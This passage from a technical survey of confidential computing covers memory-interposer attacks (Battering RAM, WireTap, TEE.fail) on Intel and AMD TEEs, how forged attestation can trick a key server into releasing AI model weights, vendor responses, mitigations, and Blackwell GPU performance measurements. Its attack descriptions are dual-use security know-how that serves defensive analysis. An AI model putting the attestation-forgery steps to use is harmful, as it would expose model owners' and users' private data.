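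Battering RAM uses an interposer to interfere with memory traffic. The interposer behaves normally during the startup check for aliased addresses, then redirects protected addresses to memory that the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). Intel and AMD had strengthened that check after BadRAM, an attack that some of the same researchers published in 2024. Once the addresses are redirected, the attacker can corrupt encrypted data or replay an old copy. KU Leuven says the interposer cost less than €50 and that limited physical access to the motherboard is enough.

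The WireTap researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), say that WireTap and Battering RAM exploit complementary properties of deterministic encryption, with WireTap mainly breaching confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly breaching integrity. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) also names deterministic encryption as a root cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail. However, WireTap and Battering RAM need different fixes. Randomizing the encryption would stop an observer from recognizing repeated values, but it would not stop an attacker from replaying old data unless the processor also kept a trusted record of which copy is the latest.

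WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on DDR4, the older generation of server memory. TEE.fail exploits the same weakness as WireTap, but on DDR5, which current servers use. Chuang and colleagues tested it on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and AMD's Zen 5 server processors. Intel's announcement on TEE.fail also lists fourth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6.

TEE.fail also compromised TDX. Intel's attestation for SGX and TDX depends on the same small Intel-signed enclave, which certifies a machine's other attestation keys. The researchers extracted that enclave's key from a machine that Intel's verification system rated "UpToDate", its highest level of trust. They could then sign reports for software running with no protection. The Ritual engineer says this takes about 15 minutes and that one forged TDX report passed verification even though its measurements were nonsense.

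| Attack | What the interposer does | Weakness | Memory | Products | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Redirects and replays data | No freshness, and an address check only at startup | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
| WireTap | Records data | Deterministic encryption | DDR4 | SGX | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Records data | Deterministic encryption | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

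When the researchers disclosed TEE.fail, there was no evidence that anyone had used it outside a laboratory, according to The Hacker News.

### How a stolen processor key undermines a GPU

Nobody broke the encryption in NVIDIA's GPUs or extracted a key from one. TEE.fail defeated their protection through the processor beside them.

A customer who rents a confidential GPU should check two attestation reports. The GPU's report, which depends on NVIDIA's keys, shows that the chip is genuine and in confidential mode. The processor's report shows that the virtual machine using the GPU is isolated from the operator. The customer needs both because the driver in that virtual machine holds the keys for the encrypted connection to the GPU and controls everything the GPU does. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* quotes the researchers calling confidential virtual machines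 the "trust anchor" of NVIDIA's system.

With a stolen Intel key, an operator can defeat the pair of checks as follows:

1. The operator starts an ordinary virtual machine, whose memory the hypervisor can read.
2. The operator forges a processor report that describes it as a confidential virtual machine running the software the customer expects.
3. The operator obtains a genuine GPU report. It can come from a confidential GPU in a different computer.
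4. The customer finds that both reports are valid and sends the private data or the key to the model's weights.

The challenge in an attestation report does not prevent this, because the operator can pass it on to the other computer. Software inside a real confidential virtual machine could check that the GPU is the one attached to it, but here the operator controls that software and uses the forged report to hide that control.

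Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the attack on dstack, Phala's software for running applications in TDX virtual machines. They ran two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without any TEE protection. They got both through the NVIDIA check by presenting an NVIDIA report from another computer as their own.

The forgery worked because Intel's attestation keys pass through main memory. Sakurai names SGX and TDX as the designs with this problem. On AMD's chips, a separate security processor signs the attestation reports, and TEE.fail did not extract that processor's key. The researchers instead took keys from programs running inside AMD's confidential virtual machines.

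### AMD's ciphertext hiding

AMD had already responded to software attacks on deterministic encryption with ciphertext hiding, the option that stops a hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's ciphertext. Similarly, a hypervisor that reads private memory in Intel's TDX gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext.

Both measures act on requests that go through the processor. AMD did not change how the processor encrypts the data it sends to the memory modules. An interposer captures that data directly from the wires, without making a request that the processor could refuse, so it exposes the same repeating ciphertexts that the hypervisor could previously read.

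Chuang and colleagues confirmed this on a Zen 5 processor with ciphertext hiding enabled. They extracted signing keys from the OpenSSL encryption library as it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. OpenSSL's signing code is constant-time, meaning its running time and the addresses it uses do not depend on the key. This is the standard defence against side channels, but the stored values still depend on the key, and an observer can see which of them repeat because the encryption is deterministic.

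### What the chipmakers replied

AMD's brief *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) acknowledges that the researchers compromised the confidentiality of encrypted data in a running system. AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, and it refers readers to the threat model it published in 2020.

Intel also calls the attacks out of scope and cites its own 2021 paper. It states that AES-XTS gives limited confidentiality against a physical attacker and no protection against alteration or replay. It therefore did not plan to assign the attacks a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel believes customers should understand how well the machines they rely on are physically protected.

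NVIDIA's position is harder to reconcile with these replies. In the white paper that Nertney and Mandakolathur updated in August 2025, two months before TEE.fail, NVIDIA requires a processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV for confidential mode. It also presents encryption of the PCIe link between processor and GPU as a safeguard against physical attacks. But the keys for that link are in the processor's memory, and Intel's and AMD's threat models exclude tapping of the wires between processor and memory.

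The researchers do not dispute that the vendors had published these limits, but they object to how people use the products. Many services adopted TEEs so that their users would not have to trust the operator, and some blockchain networks let anyone with a valid attestation report join from any location. Chuang and colleagues also address the claim, common among such services, that physical attacks require a laboratory and expensive equipment. AMD had made a similar argument in 2020. An attacker still needs access to the server, but a hobbyist can now afford the equipment.

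The vendors also exclude basic physical attacks, such as monitoring a bus, that the Confidential Computing Consortium expects confidential computing to address.

### A trusted cloud with compromised software

Suppose a hospital rents a server from a large cloud company. It trusts the company's staff and buildings but worries that a remote attacker could take over the hypervisor. The vendors' position mostly holds in this case, because the attacker cannot install an interposer over a network, and SEV-SNP and TDX were designed to withstand a hostile hypervisor. The Ritual engineer describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. Installing an interposer there would involve several people and would probably leave traces.

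An attack is possible even if nobody touches the cloud's own machines. The attacker could buy a server, extract its attestation key at home, and use the compromised hypervisor or network to redirect the hospital's connection to that server. If the hospital checks only that the processor is genuine and up to date, it will accept the server's report. Sakurai calls this a proxy or relay attack. To prevent it, the hospital has to check that the report comes from one of the cloud company's processors.

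In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described a second problem, a software-only attack on EPYC Milan, the AMD server processors from 2021 that introduced SEV-SNP. The researchers exploited a flaw in how AMD's security processor decrypts firmware to run their own code on it, then extracted the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Anyone with the seed can produce keys for any firmware version, including a fully patched one, so a report of up-to-date firmware proves little. The attack applies to one older generation, but it is more serious for this hospital than TEE.fail because the attacker needs no access to the building.

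Trusted staff may also have to act under a legal order. The Ritual engineer considers this a more realistic danger than an intruder with an interposer, since a compelled operator could quietly change firmware or collect data at the edges of the TEE. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025, describes the technology's purpose as making compelled disclosure too expensive, which is a more modest aim than removing the operator from the trust boundary.

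### Model weights in a stranger's building

An AI company might run its model on someone else's servers, in a building it does not control. The weights would arrive encrypted, and the company's key server would release the decryption key to any machine with valid attestation reports.

The building's owner needs to extract an Intel attestation key only once, from any suitable server. The owner can then forge an attestation report, receive the decryption key and copy the weights from an ordinary machine. The GPU's internal protections don't prevent this, because the weights need not reach a confidential GPU. The owner can work undisturbed and discard a server if an attempt goes wrong. A few thousand dollars is little to spend on a model that a competitor would want.

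The attack on Secret shows that protecting the attestation keys would not be enough. Chuang and colleagues also took a private key directly from the enclave of a Secret node, and that key gave them the master key for the whole network. An AI company's decryption key would be similarly exposed, since it also must be in the machine's memory while the software uses it.

The researchers' objection is decisive for this company, because a product that excludes physical attacks from its scope does not cover the company's main risk. Spreading the model over several hosts would increase that risk. As the Ritual engineer points out, running the same work with several operators protects its integrity, because one honest operator can expose a wrong answer. But it weakens confidentiality, because every operator who holds the secret could leak it.

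### Repairs in hardware and software

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption engine through microcode, the updatable code inside a processor. Servers already in use will therefore keep this weakness for as long as they run.

The researchers recommend software countermeasures, such as mixing random data into each write, but The Hacker News reports that these are likely to be expensive. Developers would also have to apply them to every routine that handles a secret.

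New processors could randomize the encryption in hardware. In *Counters and Nonces for Mitigating Ciphertext Side Channels*, Peters, Alich and colleagues (2026) propose encrypting each line of data with a small random number, or nonce, stored alongside it. Fetching extra values on every memory access would normally slow the processor down, as it did with SGX, so their design keeps the nonces in error-correction memory, which is read together with the data. They report an overhead of about 2 percent, including room for an integrity check.

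Even a short nonce makes a dictionary much harder to build. With an n-bit nonce, the same value written twice to the same address gives the same ciphertext with probability

1 ÷ 2ⁿ

This chance is 1 in 256 with an 8-bit nonce and 1 in 65,536 with a 16-bit nonce. An observer who wanted a complete dictionary would have to record up to 65,536 ciphertexts for each value at each address instead of one. However, the nonces take space from error correction, and Intel's ownership bits and check values already use that space.

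Storing nonces in external memory does not restore freshness, because an attacker with an interposer could save a line together with its nonce and check value and later put all three back. Detecting this requires a record on the chip, which the integrity tree provided. Extending SGX's tree over all of memory reduced throughput by 42 percent in the simulation by Taassori and colleagues. Chuang and colleagues list the problem for further research.

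Intel says that its cryptographic integrity mode, which weakens error correction, gives additional protection against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM. Intel offers the mode on fifth-generation Xeons and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. Battering RAM worked on third-generation machines, whose owners would have to replace their hardware to get it. The mode does not protect against WireTap or TEE.fail because neither attack alters data. It also does not detect replay, and the security company Fortanix has warned Intel about a possible attack using a replay-capable interposer.

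### Checking who controls a machine

The other approach is to keep attackers away from the hardware and let customers verify that someone is doing so. Every processor that supports these TEEs has a unique identifier. An organization can record the identifiers of its own machines and sign a certificate for each one. A customer's verifier then compares the identifier in the certificate with the one in the attestation evidence.

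Checking reports against the cloud company's list of machines also catches forgeries. A stolen Intel key comes with an Intel certificate that identifies the processor it came from, and an attacker cannot change that identifier. If the key came from a server outside the company, the report will not match any machine on the list.

Several such schemes exist, and Sakurai compares them:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Where it works | Reported cost or limit |
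|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | SEV-SNP | Mainly for cloud providers |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX, TDX | Intel processors only |
| TEE Anchor | Any organization | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA | About 5 milliseconds per check |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Confidential virtual machines | About 300 or 550 milliseconds per TPM report |
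| Proof of Cloud | A group of independent organizations | Registered processors | In-person checks and a majority vote |

A TPM is a separate security component that stores keys and signs reports. The 550-millisecond figure is for a TPM chip, while software that imitates one takes 300 milliseconds. *Mind the Gap*, a post on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, explains that Data Center Execution Assurance combines two roots of trust, one from the chipmaker and one from the data centre's operator. Sakurai objects that the TPM gives attackers another component to target.

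TEE Anchor, Sakurai's own design, added 5.2 milliseconds, or 36 percent, to the time needed to verify a TDX report. The verifier runs this check when it attests a machine, not for each token, so it does not slow down a language model. Of all the repairs, these checks reduce speed the least, and they work on existing hardware.

Adoption was uneven after the attacks. The Ritual engineer found that Microsoft's Azure signed a statement tying each confidential virtual machine to its cloud, while Google had no equivalent for its standard TDX and SEV-SNP machines. Someone could run Google's published firmware on a private server and produce an attestation that looked the same as one from Google's cloud. Intel had not yet released the software for its ownership endorsements, but by September 2026, according to Sakurai, it was shipping that software with its standard attestation tools. Every blockchain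 network that responded publicly either already restricted who could run a machine or began to do so.

A certificate identifies the organization responsible for a machine, but the customer still has to trust that organization's locks, staff and suppliers. For the AI company in the second case, a valid certificate would only confirm that its weights are in the stranger's building. The company would need its own guards or a locked enclosure there, and none of these schemes includes that cost.

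In the longer term, the Trustless TEE Initiative hopes to make hardware that needs no such endorsement. One of its projects is a signing chip that regenerates its key from tiny physical variations in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing tends to destroy these variations. The Ritual engineer describes the work as a four-year programme. Such a chip could protect an attestation key in a building that an attacker controls, but data the processor kept in external memory would still need randomized encryption and replay protection.

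## 2024 to 2026: Blackwell encrypts the links between GPUs

On Hopper servers, the bounce buffer slowed traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, and Protected PCIe left NVLink traffic unencrypted. In March 2024, NVIDIA announced its next GPU generation, Blackwell, with hardware to address both problems. New circuits encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed. Support for TEE-I/O lets a GPU read and write a confidential virtual machine's private memory over an encrypted PCIe link, without the bounce buffer.

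A driver update made NVLink encryption usable. TEE-I/O also needs support from the processor and the operating system, and the Blackwell servers that researchers measured in 2026 still used bounce buffers.

### How TEE-I/O works

TEE-I/O relies on two parts of the PCIe standard. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the traffic on a PCIe link. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) defines how a confidential virtual machine establishes trust in a device and gives it access to private memory. On the server, the TEE Security Manager runs both. AMD puts it in the firmware of a separate security processor, while Intel uses the TDX module.

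Connecting a GPU takes six steps:

1. The host's operating system asks the security manager to connect to the GPU.
2. The security manager checks the GPU's certificates and opens a secure session with it, using a protocol called SPDM that lets two parties exchange keys over an untrusted connection.
3. The security manager installs encryption keys at both ends of the PCIe link. Circuits in the processor and the GPU then encrypt the data as it passes.
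4. The host assigns the GPU to a confidential virtual machine, and the GPU locks its configuration.
5. The virtual machine asks the security manager for evidence about the GPU and its settings. If the evidence is satisfactory, the virtual machine switches the GPU to a state called RUN.
6. The processor lets the GPU use DMA on the virtual machine's private memory.

Linux leaves the key exchange to the security manager, although it would be simpler for the host to do it. Williams (2025), in *[GIT PULL] PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, explains that the virtual machine does not trust the host, so it needs something else to certify the device at the other end of the link.

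The table shows how TEE-I/O would change a prompt's trip to the GPU and the reply's trip back.

| Stage | With a bounce buffer | With TEE-I/O |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the prompt | The driver encrypts it and copies it to shared memory | Not needed |
| Sending it to the GPU | A copy engine fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it into HBM | The GPU reads private memory directly |
| Returning a token | A copy engine encrypts it and writes it to shared memory | The GPU writes to private memory directly |
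| Receiving the token | The driver copies it to private memory and decrypts it | Not needed |

The four copies become two, as on an unprotected server. The CPU also stops encrypting data in software, so a program should no longer have to wait for that encryption.

Three groups that measured Blackwell servers (Asad and Grunseid; Verma and Drean; Yin and Wang) expect TEE-I/O to reduce the overhead, but none had a working TEE-I/O system to test. The effect on kernel launches is especially uncertain. Asad and Grunseid attribute the launch delay to the encrypted command channel between the driver and the GPU, so faster data copies might not shorten it.

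TEE-I/O could also help GPUs in different servers work together. Normally, a network card can read GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this, so data must pass through the CPU at each end. Some operators run prefill on one server and decode on another, which requires sending the KV cache between them quickly. Asad and Grunseid say this arrangement is harder to deploy in confidential mode, though they did not measure it. If the GPU and the network card both supported TDISP, they could exchange data directly again.

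IDE protects only the PCIe link. The prompt would still be in main memory under deterministic encryption, so an attacker could use a memory interposer, as in TEE.fail.

### Why servers still used bounce buffers in 2026

A server can use TEE-I/O only if its processor, GPU, firmware and drivers all support it. Any PCIe switch between the processor and the GPU must also pass the encrypted traffic through. Intel calls its version TDX Connect, and AMD calls its version SEV-TIO. Intel (2025) published a specification for TDX Connect in June 2025, but in August 2025 Nertney and Mandakolathur still described direct encrypted transfer as a future alternative to the bounce buffer.

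Linux developers divided their work into four phases, which Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, lists as follows:

1. The host encrypts the PCIe link.
2. The host locks the device's configuration, and the virtual machine accepts the device.
3. The device gains direct access to private memory.
4. The virtual machine can check the device's certificates and measurements.

The bounce buffer remains necessary until phase 3. In December 2025, Williams submitted the shared framework for Linux 6.19, along with phase 1 for AMD processors. Kardashevskiy posted AMD's phase 2 for review in February 2026.

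Intel's work was further behind. In March 2026, Xu posted *PCI/TSM* (2026), a set of 31 patches for phase 1 on Intel processors. He aimed to include them in Linux 7.1, a schedule he called "quite aggressive". The April update for this part of Linux 7.1 contained only one patch (Torvalds, 2026).

The servers in the 2026 benchmarks all had Intel processors and ran Linux versions that did not yet include Intel's phase 1. Yin and Wang used version 6.14, and Asad and Grunseid used 7.0.9. NVIDIA ran Linux 6.17 on the host and 6.8 in the virtual machine for the benchmark in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. An AMD server with Linux 6.19 could have encrypted its PCIe link, but it would still have needed bounce buffers.

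### Encryption on NVLink

NVLink encryption arrived later than the Blackwell chips, although NVIDIA controls the GPUs, the switches and the driver and so did not have to wait for Linux or the processor makers. NVIDIA's release notes for driver 580 list Blackwell only in the mode that gives a confidential virtual machine one GPU. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that NVLink did not appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs. The user later confirmed that eight B200s worked with full NVLink encryption under driver 590.

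A respondent in the thread explained that NVLink has its own encryption hardware, which runs at nearly the link's full speed, so it avoids the slow software encryption that PCIe traffic needs.

Asad and Grunseid measured the links between four B200s with confidential mode off and on. They tested data transfers that used the GPUs' copy engines and transfers that used their ordinary computing units. They also tested all-reduce and all-to-all, in which every GPU sends different data to every other GPU.

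| Test | Protection off | Protection on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading with copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | 12% less |
| Writing with copy engines | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | 11% less |
| Reading with computing units | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | 18% less |
| Writing with computing units | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | 18% less |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 16% less |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 13% less |
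| Median delay of a short write | 3.7 microseconds | 14.5 microseconds | 3.9 times as long |

The paper's own bandwidth figures work out to a loss of 16 percent for all-reduce and 13 percent for all-to-all, although it reports 10 percent for both. The corrected losses are about the same as for plain copies. Asad and Grunseid say the two operations lose less because they overlap their transfers and so hide some of the delay, but the corrected figures show no such difference.

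The first four rows are probably totals for all the GPUs. Four GPUs form 12 sender-and-receiver pairs, and 9,170 divided by 12 is about 764 gigabytes per second. That is plausible for a connection that can carry 900 in each direction. The all-reduce figures are much lower, perhaps because the test averaged the results for small and large messages. If so, the 16 percent loss includes both the fixed delay of small messages and the lower bandwidth of large ones.

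These tests measure the total effect of confidential mode on traffic between GPUs. They do not isolate the effect of encryption, because confidential mode also changes how the GPUs start each transfer and prevents the switches from adding up data.

### Why small exchanges are slow

Verma and Drean compared eight B300s, which encrypt NVLink traffic, with eight H200s, which do not. If encryption caused most of the delay, small exchanges should have slowed down much more on the B300s.

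| Measurement | B300, NVLink encrypted | H200, NVLink in plaintext |
|---|---|---|
| Time added to each small exchange | 10–15 microseconds | 9–13 microseconds |
| Bandwidth kept on large transfers | 89% | 94% |

The added delay was nearly the same. Verma and Drean conclude that its main cause is the preparation that the GPU's secure firmware does before each exchange, not encryption. For short writes on the B200, Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode added 10.8 microseconds, which is within this range.

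The comparison is good evidence that a delay of this size can occur without encryption. It does not prove that the delay has the same cause in both generations, because the GPUs also differ in hardware and firmware. Encryption could still account for a few microseconds of the B300's delay. NVIDIA's firmware is closed, so outside researchers cannot trace the delay to a particular step.

The B300s also lost more bandwidth on large transfers, 11 percent compared with 6 percent. Encryption and the loss of arithmetic in the switches may each account for some of the difference.

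The size of a message determines whether the delay or the lower bandwidth matters more. Suppose a link carries 764 gigabytes per second without protection and 89 percent of that, or 680, with it. Each exchange also takes 12 microseconds longer:

added time = 12 microseconds + bytes × (1/680 − 1/764) nanoseconds

The lower bandwidth adds more time than the fixed delay only for messages larger than about 75 megabytes. For example, a model might represent each token with 8,192 numbers of 2 bytes each. During decode with 32 users, one all-reduce combines about half a megabyte, and nearly all the added time comes from the fixed delay. During prefill of an 8,000-token prompt, it combines about 131 megabytes, and the lower bandwidth adds more time.

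Even with encryption, NVLink is far faster than the path through the CPU. Yin and Wang measured 510 gigabytes per second between two B300s in a confidential virtual machine, about 45 times the rate they measured from CPU to GPU in confidential mode. They did not repeat the NVLink test without protection, so their result does not show how much encryption slows the link. When they turned NVLink off, NVIDIA's communication library fell back to an ordinary network protocol and reached only about 10 megabytes per second.

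### An all-reduce without help from the switch

Under Protected PCIe on Hopper, plaintext passed through the NVSwitches, so tenants had to trust them. Blackwell's switches are outside the trust boundary and carry only ciphertext. An operator who taps a link or tampers with a switch should therefore learn only how much data is moving and when.

The drawback is that the switches can no longer add. NVIDIA's technology for arithmetic inside the switch is called NVLink SHARP, and programs use it through a feature called multicast. Suppose four GPUs have computed the partial results 3, 5, 2 and 6. With multicast, the all-reduce works as follows:

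1. Each GPU sends its number to the switch.
2. The switch adds the numbers and gets 16.
3. The switch sends 16 to every GPU.

With encryption, the switch receives four ciphertexts. Adding these would produce a meaningless number, so confidential mode disables multicast and the GPUs do the addition themselves. One common method is the ring used in Lee and colleagues' training tests. Each GPU decrypts the piece it receives, adds its own numbers and sends the result to the next GPU. With four GPUs, this takes three rounds, and distributing the finished totals takes three more.

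In a ring of n GPUs, each GPU sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of its data. For 16 megabytes on eight GPUs, that is 28 megabytes in 14 rounds. With multicast, each GPU sends its 16 megabytes to the switch once. The ring also occupies computing units that could otherwise run the model. For small messages, AI software often uses methods with fewer rounds, but the GPUs still do the additions.

The effect depends on how an operator divides the model among GPUs. Tensor parallelism is affected most because it needs an all-reduce after each main stage of every layer. Multicast does little for the all-to-all exchanges that models use when their sub-networks are on different GPUs, because those exchanges compute no shared total.

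Some programs lose more than the switch's ability to do arithmetic. Verma and Drean found that optimized GPU functions sometimes cannot run without multicast, even if they use it only for a small part of their work. The serving program then falls back to slower functions. Developers can avoid this by rewriting the optimized functions to use ordinary GPU memory.

Verma and Drean attribute Blackwell's larger slowdown than Hopper's in confidential mode mainly to the loss of multicast and slower kernel launches. They expect NVIDIA to fix the slower launches but consider the loss of multicast a consequence of the design. They did not report how much time the loss of multicast adds by itself.

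In principle, NVIDIA could give the switches keys so that they could decrypt the data, add it up and encrypt the total. Tenants would then have to trust and attest the switches again, and a switch that served several tenants would hold keys for all of them.

### Renting part of a server

Encryption also makes it safer for several tenants to share the switches. Under Protected PCIe, one tenant had to take all eight GPUs. Yin and Wang found that the operator of a B300 server can divide it into partitions of 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs. A model with 400 gigabytes of weights fits on two B300s, so its owner can rent two GPUs instead of eight.

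The operator cannot combine GPUs freely. The server has 15 predefined partitions:

| GPUs in partition | Number available |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 |

A tenant who needs three GPUs has to rent four. Two free GPUs may also be unusable as a pair if they belong to different predefined partitions. Activating or deactivating a partition takes 10 to 20 seconds.

Yin and Wang ran two confidential tenants at once, each with two GPUs. Each tenant could see only its own GPUs, and both reported that NVLink was working normally. In another test, two tenants with four GPUs each started together and passed GPU attestation, but a software problem prevented any computation on them. A bug in the operator's software also prevented a full test with eight GPUs, but other groups have run confidential workloads on all eight GPUs of a Blackwell server.

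### The routing software that tenants cannot check

A program called Fabric Manager, which runs on the operator's side, sets up the partitions and programs the routing tables that determine where the switches send data. A tenant can check the attestations of the processor and the GPUs, and the state of the NVLink connections as seen from inside the virtual machine. But according to Yin and Wang, the tenant cannot check which version of Fabric Manager is running, how the operator has configured it, or what the routing tables contain.

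Hopper's attestation in Protected PCIe mode covered the switches because they handled plaintext. On Blackwell, encryption should keep data secret even if a hostile operator sends it to the wrong GPU, provided that only the tenant's GPUs have the keys. Nertney and Mandakolathur do not explain in their white paper how GPUs agree on their NVLink keys, so tenants have to trust that no other GPU has them. The operator can still delay or block traffic, but the published threat models exclude denial of service.

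It is also unclear how well the encryption detects altered data. Asad and Grunseid describe NVLink traffic as encrypted and protected against tampering. But in the same sentence they describe GPU memory as encrypted, whereas Yin and Wang say that the memory holds data in plaintext and a firewall protects it.

Yin and Wang suggest that NVIDIA could move Fabric Manager into its own attested virtual machine and have it sign the routing tables. Until then, they argue, cloud providers should tell customers that confidential tenants with several GPUs depend on software the operator controls. A tenant with a single GPU and no NVLink does not have this dependency.

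### The RTX PRO 6000 and memory outside the package

NVIDIA also offers confidential mode on the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a cheaper GPU on a plug-in card. It has 96 gigabytes of GDDR7 memory instead of HBM, and it lacks NVLink. Driver 580 allows one such card per confidential virtual machine.

NVIDIA justified leaving the H100's memory unencrypted because the memory was inside the GPU's package. That argument does not apply to GDDR7, because its chips are on the circuit board around the GPU. An attacker could try to reach the wires between those chips and the GPU without opening the package.

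It is unclear how NVIDIA protects these wires. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against interposers on "buses such as PCIe and DDR memory" as a goal, but do not mention GDDR7. In its 2026 post, NVIDIA says the card supports confidential computing but does not describe its memory protection. Yin and Wang tested the card and state that confidential mode protects GPU memory with a firewall and does not encrypt it, but they base this on Gu and colleagues' study of the H100, so it does not settle the question for GDDR7.

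Speed tests also cannot show whether the GPU encrypts its memory or only blocks access to it with a firewall. Yin and Wang found that work inside the GPU ran at nearly full speed. A firewall would produce that result, and hardware encryption without an integrity tree could produce almost the same one because it uses no extra memory bandwidth.

Tapping GDDR7 would probably be harder than the attacks of 2025, because GDDR7 chips have no slot for an interposer. Each data wire on the card also carries about 25 gigabits per second, roughly five times the rate of the DDR5 memory in Yin and Wang's server. But these are practical obstacles, and the price of equipment for tapping server memory fell quickly once researchers tried to reduce it. Without documentation from NVIDIA, a customer who distrusts the people with physical access to the server should assume that the card's memory holds plaintext.

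## 2026: where the slowdown on Blackwell arises and how software reduces it

In 2026, three companies that sell confidential computing measured how much confidential mode slows Blackwell servers, and NVIDIA published its own figures. The reported losses range from about 1 percent of throughput to more than half. Much of this variation comes from the serving software. Programs written for ordinary GPUs repeatedly pause for commands and small copies, which take almost no time without confidential mode but longer with it.

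### Four sets of measurements

Yin and Wang work at Phala, Verma and Drean at Tinfoil, and Asad and Grunseid at Confidential.ai. These three companies sell confidential computing and NVIDIA sells the GPUs, so all four have a commercial reason to show that the overhead is small or that good engineering makes it small. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), for example, reports losses of up to 27.6 percent and recommends the company's platform for managing them.

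The tests used three serving programs. vLLM and SGLang are open-source, while TensorRT-LLM is NVIDIA's own.

| Source | Blackwell hardware | Serving software | Models | Lost throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Wang | One B300, RTX PRO 6000 | vLLM | Mostly 26 to 35 billion weights | 13–28% at full load |
| Verma and Drean | One to eight B300s | vLLM, TensorRT-LLM, SGLang | Gemma 4 31B, Kimi K2.6 | About 1–57% |
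| Asad and Grunseid | One to eight B200s | vLLM, SGLang with and without patches | 8 to 397 billion weights | Under 1% to 48% |
| NVIDIA | B300s, number not stated | Patched SGLang | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% |

Each of the four groups ran the same software with protection off and on, so its own comparison is reasonably fair. Comparisons between groups are much weaker because the models, software versions and loads differ. Most results also come from single runs. Yin and Wang had to return their borrowed B300 server before they could repeat everything, and they interpret only large effects.

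### NVIDIA's 98 percent

In a headline, NVIDIA gives the performance of confidential mode as 98 percent of normal, but in the text below it the company writes "up to 98%". NVIDIA tested 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests, and only two reached 98 percent of normal throughput. Losses ranged from 1.0 to 7.5 percent and averaged 3.9 percent. The largest loss occurred with prompts of 1,024 tokens and 128 simultaneous requests. With prompts of 8,192 tokens, the loss never exceeded 3.6 percent.

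These figures are still low, but NVIDIA obtained them with a version of SGLang it had patched for confidential mode. It also ran the unprotected baseline without symmetric memory, an SGLang option meant to speed up exchanges between GPUs. If that option would have made the baseline faster, the loss against the best unprotected server is larger than the table shows. NVIDIA says it also measured time to first token, but it left those results out of the table.

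### What each command and copy costs

All four groups agree that arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost full speed. Yin and Wang, for example, measured matrix multiplication at 0.998 of its normal speed. Asad and Grunseid add that confidential mode does not raise power consumption and uses only a fixed 700 megabytes of a B200's memory. The delays arise when a GPU communicates with the CPU or with other GPUs.

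| Operation | Protection off | Protection on |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing a kernel launch on one B200 (Asad and Grunseid) | 3.5 microseconds | 15.7 microseconds |
| Checking that the GPU has finished, on one B200 (Asad and Grunseid) | 1.62 microseconds | 1.67 microseconds |
| Issuing a kernel launch on a B300 (Verma and Drean) | 7.4 microseconds | 26 microseconds |
| Launching and waiting for the result on a B300 (Verma and Drean) | 14 microseconds | 55 microseconds |
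| Copying 32 bytes from a Blackwell GPU (Yin and Wang) | 17 microseconds | 40 microseconds |

Launches slow down more when a confidential virtual machine has several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds per launch on an eight-GPU machine. Verma and Drean found that the overhead doubled when they went from one B300 to two, while Hopper showed no such jump. They do not know why. Most of the added time came from preparation before the encryption, which happens inside NVIDIA's closed software.

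In confidential mode, large copies are slower from pinned memory than from ordinary memory, the reverse of the usual order. Without protection, Verma and Drean measured 55.7 gigabytes per second from pinned memory and 19.2 from ordinary memory. With protection on, they measured only 4 to 11 gigabytes per second from pinned memory and 15 from ordinary memory. Programmers normally use pinned memory to speed up transfers, so a program tuned for normal GPUs uses the slower method in confidential mode. TensorRT-LLM now switches some of its transfers to ordinary memory in that mode.

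A faster cipher would not help much. When Yin and Wang turned off only the processor's newer, wider encryption instructions, the transfer rate in both directions fell by just 3.4 percent. The CPU's encryption still clearly matters, because turning off the basic instructions cut the rate from 40.4 to 5.5 gigabytes per second.

### A step of 4.5 milliseconds

In Asad and Grunseid's vLLM test, which served Qwen3.5-9B to eight users on one B200, protection added 2.28 milliseconds to each 4.51-millisecond step. About 185 launches, each taking 12 microseconds longer, would account for nearly all of that. But Asad and Grunseid calculated the 185 by dividing the added time by 12 microseconds, so the match is weaker evidence than an independent count would be. They say the figure equals the number of pieces into which vLLM divides the step, but they do not publish a separate count.

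If a new GPU does the same computing in half the time, 2.26 milliseconds, the CPU still sends 185 commands, and each still takes 12 microseconds longer. The protected step then takes 2.26 + 2.28 = 4.54 milliseconds, about twice as long as the unprotected one, and the throughput loss rises from about 33 to 50 percent. The protected server's time per step falls from 6.79 to 4.54 milliseconds, but it speeds up less than the unprotected server.

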